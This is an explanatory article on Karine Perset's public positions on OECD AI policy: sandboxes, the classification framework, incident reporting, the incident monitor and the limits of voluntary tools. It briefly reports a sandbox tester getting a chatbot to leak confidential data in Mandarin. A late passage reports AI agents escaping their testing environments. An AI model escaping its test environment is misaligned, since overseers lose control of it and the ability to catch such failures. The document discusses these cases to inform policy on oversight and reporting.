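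Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* lists Costa Rica, Italy, Japan and the Inter-American Development Bank among the toolkit's contributors. The OECD concluded from developing it that good AI policy depends heavily on a country's institutions and how far it has adopted digital technology, and that the risks of advanced AI often call for international cooperation. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they limit what a toolkit can do. A ministry can use it to learn what others have tried, but still has to judge whether the same policy would work at home, and no single government can settle the international questions by using it.

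## What Perset has said in public about AI policy

Perset has made her known public statements about AI as an OECD official, and they have changed little since 2020. She wants governments to match their rules to the risk, to test systems and rules on a small scale first, and to use common definitions and data.

### Policy experiments

Perset sets out her views most fully in *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*, an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies the effects of technology on society. She was the administrator of OECD.AI at the time. The interview is undated but probably took place between late 2020 and November 2021, because Perset refers to an outline of the OECD's classification framework that went online in late 2020, and the introduction mentions an upcoming UNESCO meeting in November 2021.

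Perset said governments should move slowly in regulating a technology as new as AI. Strict rules can hold back innovation, including work that makes AI safer, such as software for detecting bias. She had taken a similar view of IPv6, wanting governments to help rather than regulate. But she also said that rules on AI should promote safety and give firms legal certainty, and that legal certainty was hard to achieve.

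In the meantime she favoured policy experiments, in which a government tries something on a limited scale, evaluates and modifies it, and then expands, shrinks or abandons it depending on the results. This gives the authorities control over the test conditions and lets them see how a system behaves before many people depend on it. The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes can facilitate experimentation in artificial intelligence* explains one of the OECD AI Principles in almost the same words, so her answer is less personal than it sounds.

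The best-known experiment of this kind is the regulatory sandbox, in which firms test a product under supervision and usually get a temporary waiver from particular legal requirements. Perset helped lead the drafting of the OECD report *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (Muñoz Ferrandis, Perset and Yokomori, 2023). In November 2025 she moderated a webinar about sandboxes, for which the OECD listed her as acting head of division. She was deputy head by March 2026, when she and Anna Pietikäinen wrote up the lessons in *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*.

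Their best example comes from Singapore, where 16 specialist testers checked the AI applications of 17 organisations from nine countries. One chatbot handled questions safely in English but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote in Mandarin. A legislator would be unlikely to anticipate that fault.

Perset and Pietikäinen also acknowledge that many regulators lack the technical staff to supervise complex systems, and that even Korea, which has a lot of experience with sandboxes, finds it hard to turn the results into better rules. They say sandboxes are less useful where the risks are low or the rules are already well established. One could add that a short trial with willing firms will tend to miss harms that take years to appear, or that come from firms that don't want to be supervised.

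### Classifying AI systems

Perset told the Rathenau Instituut that governance should become stricter as the risk rises. She said a voluntary ethical code may be enough for a low-risk system, but for higher risks governments will need to require stronger corporate governance, with clear mechanisms for disclosure and compliance. To regulate this way, a government first has to work out how risky a system is, and the OECD designed its classification framework to help with this.

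According to Perset's OECD.AI profile, she presented the framework in February 2021, when the draft had four dimensions. The *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) came out a year later with five dimensions, after the OECD replaced "context" with separate dimensions for the people affected and the economic setting. Perset led the drafting. More than 60 experts took part, under three co-chairs from outside the OECD, including Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic.

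One of the worked examples is a system that scores people who apply for loans:

| Dimension | What it covers | The credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Users, people affected, their choices, rights and well-being | Bank employees use it; applicants cannot opt out; it may affect equality and property rights |
| Economic Context | Sector, purpose, importance and scale | For-profit finance, in broad use; disruption would affect essential services |
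| Data & Input | Where the data come from, whose they are and how good they are | Expert rules, applicants' details and payment records; identifiable people; quality unknown |
| AI Model | How developers build the model and whether it changes in use | Proprietary mix of rules and statistics; evolves during operation |
| Task & Output | What the system does and how independently | Forecasting and reasoning; low autonomy |

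A policymaker learns from the first row that applicants have no alternative and so need a way to challenge a bad score. The second row shows that errors could reach many people and affect something they badly need. The data include fixed facts such as gender, and nobody has established their quality, so the obvious next step is to check for discrimination. Because the model changes during operation, one inspection before launch would not be enough.

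The last row is a little reassuring, because "low autonomy" means the system acts only if a human agrees. But an employee who always accepts the score adds very little protection, so a regulator would also want to know how often staff overrule it.

None of this depends much on the type of software. The OECD's *A first look at the OECD's Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* points out that essentially the same technology recommends films, where a mistake does little harm. The framework's main value is that it directs attention to how people use a system and what happens when it goes wrong. It does not produce an overall risk rating, which the OECD left for later work.

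The OECD tested the framework in June 2021 by inviting people to classify example systems online. It received over 850 responses, but only 151 people fully classified one of the seven systems. They agreed more about the people affected and the economic setting than about technical matters. Of the 26 who completed the credit-scoring example, no more than half gave the same answer about how autonomous the system was. The experts' own classification puts credit scoring under "human language technologies", although the system works on structured financial data.

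The OECD concluded that answering the technical questions required more information than is typically available, and that the framework suited specific applications better than general systems. The second limitation matters more now than in 2022, because a single general-purpose model can write software, screen job applicants and answer medical questions, and each use would need its own classification. The OECD included GPT-3, an early model of this kind, but noted that most of what the model did would depend on the final application.

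### The case for common tools

By 2022 Perset was putting more emphasis on cooperation between countries. In *Tracking AI incidents can help protect citizens from the risks of AI* (2022), which she signed as head of OECD.AI, she wrote that heavy regulation could be hard to enforce and stifle innovation, while light control could let risks continue or make some situations worse. She compared AI to climate change as a problem that no country can handle alone. She argued that governments needed facts about where AI was causing harm but were still struggling to agree on what counted as an incident.

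Perset, then acting head of the AI division, developed the argument in an interview with Kevin Werbach released on 11 September 2025. According to the episode summary on The Road to Accountable AI, she said AI was spreading quickly through every sector and that common algorithms were creating shared risks. For example, if hospitals in ten countries buy products built on the same model, a flaw in that model can harm patients in all ten. Without compatible standards and safeguards, countries risk repeating one another's mistakes.

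This is a strong argument for sharing information but a weaker one for identical safeguards, because countries that all adopt the same rule will also share any mistake in it. Perset emphasizes compatibility, which leaves room for rules to differ, and the two tools she described to Werbach mainly collect comparable information.

### Reporting AI incidents

The first tool is a standard form for reporting what went wrong. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, use a definition that the OECD had agreed the year before. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

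- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *From deepfake scams to biased AI* (2025), which Perset wrote with three colleagues, describes an incident in which a man spent ten days in jail after facial recognition software wrongly linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana, although he lived in Atlanta. If the police had noticed the bad match before arresting him, the error would probably have been a hazard, and still worth reporting.

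To design the form, the OECD collected 88 criteria from four sources: its classification framework, its portal on product recalls, its own incident monitor and an independent incident database. It kept those that appeared in at least three of the four, plus some that added essential details. Seven of the remaining 29 are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and its connection to the AI system. Someone outside the company could often answer these, and many of the technical questions are optional. Developers and operators can add what they did to stop the harm or prevent a recurrence, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*.

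Perset and her co-authors present the form as a complement to national reporting systems. Governments can use it for voluntary or mandatory reporting, but it includes no guidance on how to respond to an incident.

### What the incident monitor counts

The OECD already runs a public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, but its cases come from the news. A company called Event Registry collects articles from around the world and groups those about the same event. Software then picks out the events that involve AI incidents or hazards and sorts them by country, sector, severity and type of harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the volume at over 150,000 articles a day, but the launch post, *The OECD AI Incidents Monitor*, put it at over one million stories a day from 150,000 sources.

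The monitor can count only what journalists report. It misses harms that victims never notice and failures that companies keep secret, and it probably undercounts incidents in places with few reporters. A rising count may mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that editors have become more interested. The OECD also changed its detection method in November 2024, so comparing counts from before and after that date requires care.

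The OECD seems aware of the problem. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which measures attention. The monitor is still useful for finding cases and spotting new kinds of harm, but governments cannot use it to measure how often AI systems fail. The OECD plans to accept reports from the public and from organisations, which would fill some gaps, though companies would still choose what to submit.

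### Measuring countries' progress

The second tool Perset described to Werbach is a set of more than 250 indicators of how far countries have developed AI, covering investment, research, infrastructure and workforce skills. A ministry could use them to find, for instance, that its country has plenty of researchers but too little computing power, and then look at how a similar country dealt with that shortage.

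Such figures measure a country's capacity better than its safety. Investment and skills are fairly easy to count, but a country can have a lot of both and still do little to protect people from harm. According to the OECD's policy database, the OECD.AI Index is meant to measure trustworthy AI more directly, though a country's result will depend partly on the weight given to each component.

### Statements from 2026

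In February 2026 Perset moderated a session on open-source safety tools at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and in August TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. In Amrita Khalid's profile for TIME, which gives her title as deputy head, Perset said the OECD's definitions "aren't perfect" and described most of the work as getting 46 governments to understand the same thing in the same way.

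She also said more about accountability than in the earlier interviews. She said those responsible for an AI system must answer for both whether it works and whether it respects all the other OECD principles. "The more capable and autonomous these systems become, the more rests on that," she told TIME. She did not say who should enforce this accountability.

### Are voluntary tools enough?

The OECD's approach is weak on enforcement. Its AI Principles are not legally binding, and its policy database lists the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as non-binding, so a company that has caused serious harm can decline to report it.

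Critics of voluntary measures have made similar points about other initiatives. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means* (2026) argues that companies at the New Delhi summit made voluntary commitments on responsible AI while aiming for deployment at huge scale, with little regard for harm to people or the environment. Dixon and Frase's *AI Incidents* (2025) proposes a mandatory incident reporting system alongside voluntary reports and reports from citizens. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks on how diplomats could establish "measurable and enforceable" red lines for AI.

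In *Turning AI ambition into action*, a post of 18 February 2026 about the summit, Perset and two colleagues, Audrey Plonk and Sara Rendtorff-Smith, wrote that voluntary frameworks can complement national policies. They said these frameworks can help governments learn faster, support innovation and bring countries closer together where it matters most for safety and rights. The OECD also cannot pass laws, so without a voluntary OECD standard there may be no common standard.

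This reply has considerable merit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that researchers generally support incident reporting but have proposed different and even conflicting systems. If each country required a different one, the results would be hard to combine. Some people who want stronger measures also use the OECD's work. A second set of talks in Athens, on preventing and preparing for serious incidents, built on the OECD's incident reporting. A government that wants mandatory reporting can put the OECD's criteria into its own law.

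The reply shows that voluntary tools are useful, but it doesn't address the critics' main complaint, which is that they are insufficient. A firm that reports an incident risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to other firms and the public. Perset had met much the same problem with IPv6, where encouragement alone produced slow progress. There is no obvious reason to expect companies to be more willing to report their own failures than they were to adopt IPv6.

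The problem is worst for the most serious risks. On the OECD's website in December 2026, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé discussed recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. Outsiders may never learn of such an escape unless the developer or a victim reports it, and a monitor that relies on the news will find it only afterwards. Governments probably need to make reporting these cases a legal duty, with penalties, and the OECD's form would be a reasonable starting point for what a report should contain. Such a duty would fit Perset's position that higher risks call for compliance mechanisms, although she has not publicly proposed one.

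### Personal views and extreme risks

Perset's opinions are hard to separate from the OECD's, even in interviews, where she often says "we" and repeats agreed language. Her remarks on moving slowly with regulation and on imperfect definitions come closest to personal judgements, but she made those as an official too.

Perset has no personal view on record about whether AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, how likely that is, or whether companies should slow down. The TIME profile mentions the industry's duty to minimise "its risks to humanity", but those are Khalid's words. The classification framework says that limits on the power of some systems may be needed if they grow exponentially, and gives artificial general intelligence as an example. That is agreed OECD text, so it is poor evidence of what she thinks. Her silence isn't good evidence of optimism or alarm either,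 since an official who has to get 46 governments to agree has good reason not to take sides on a question that divides them.
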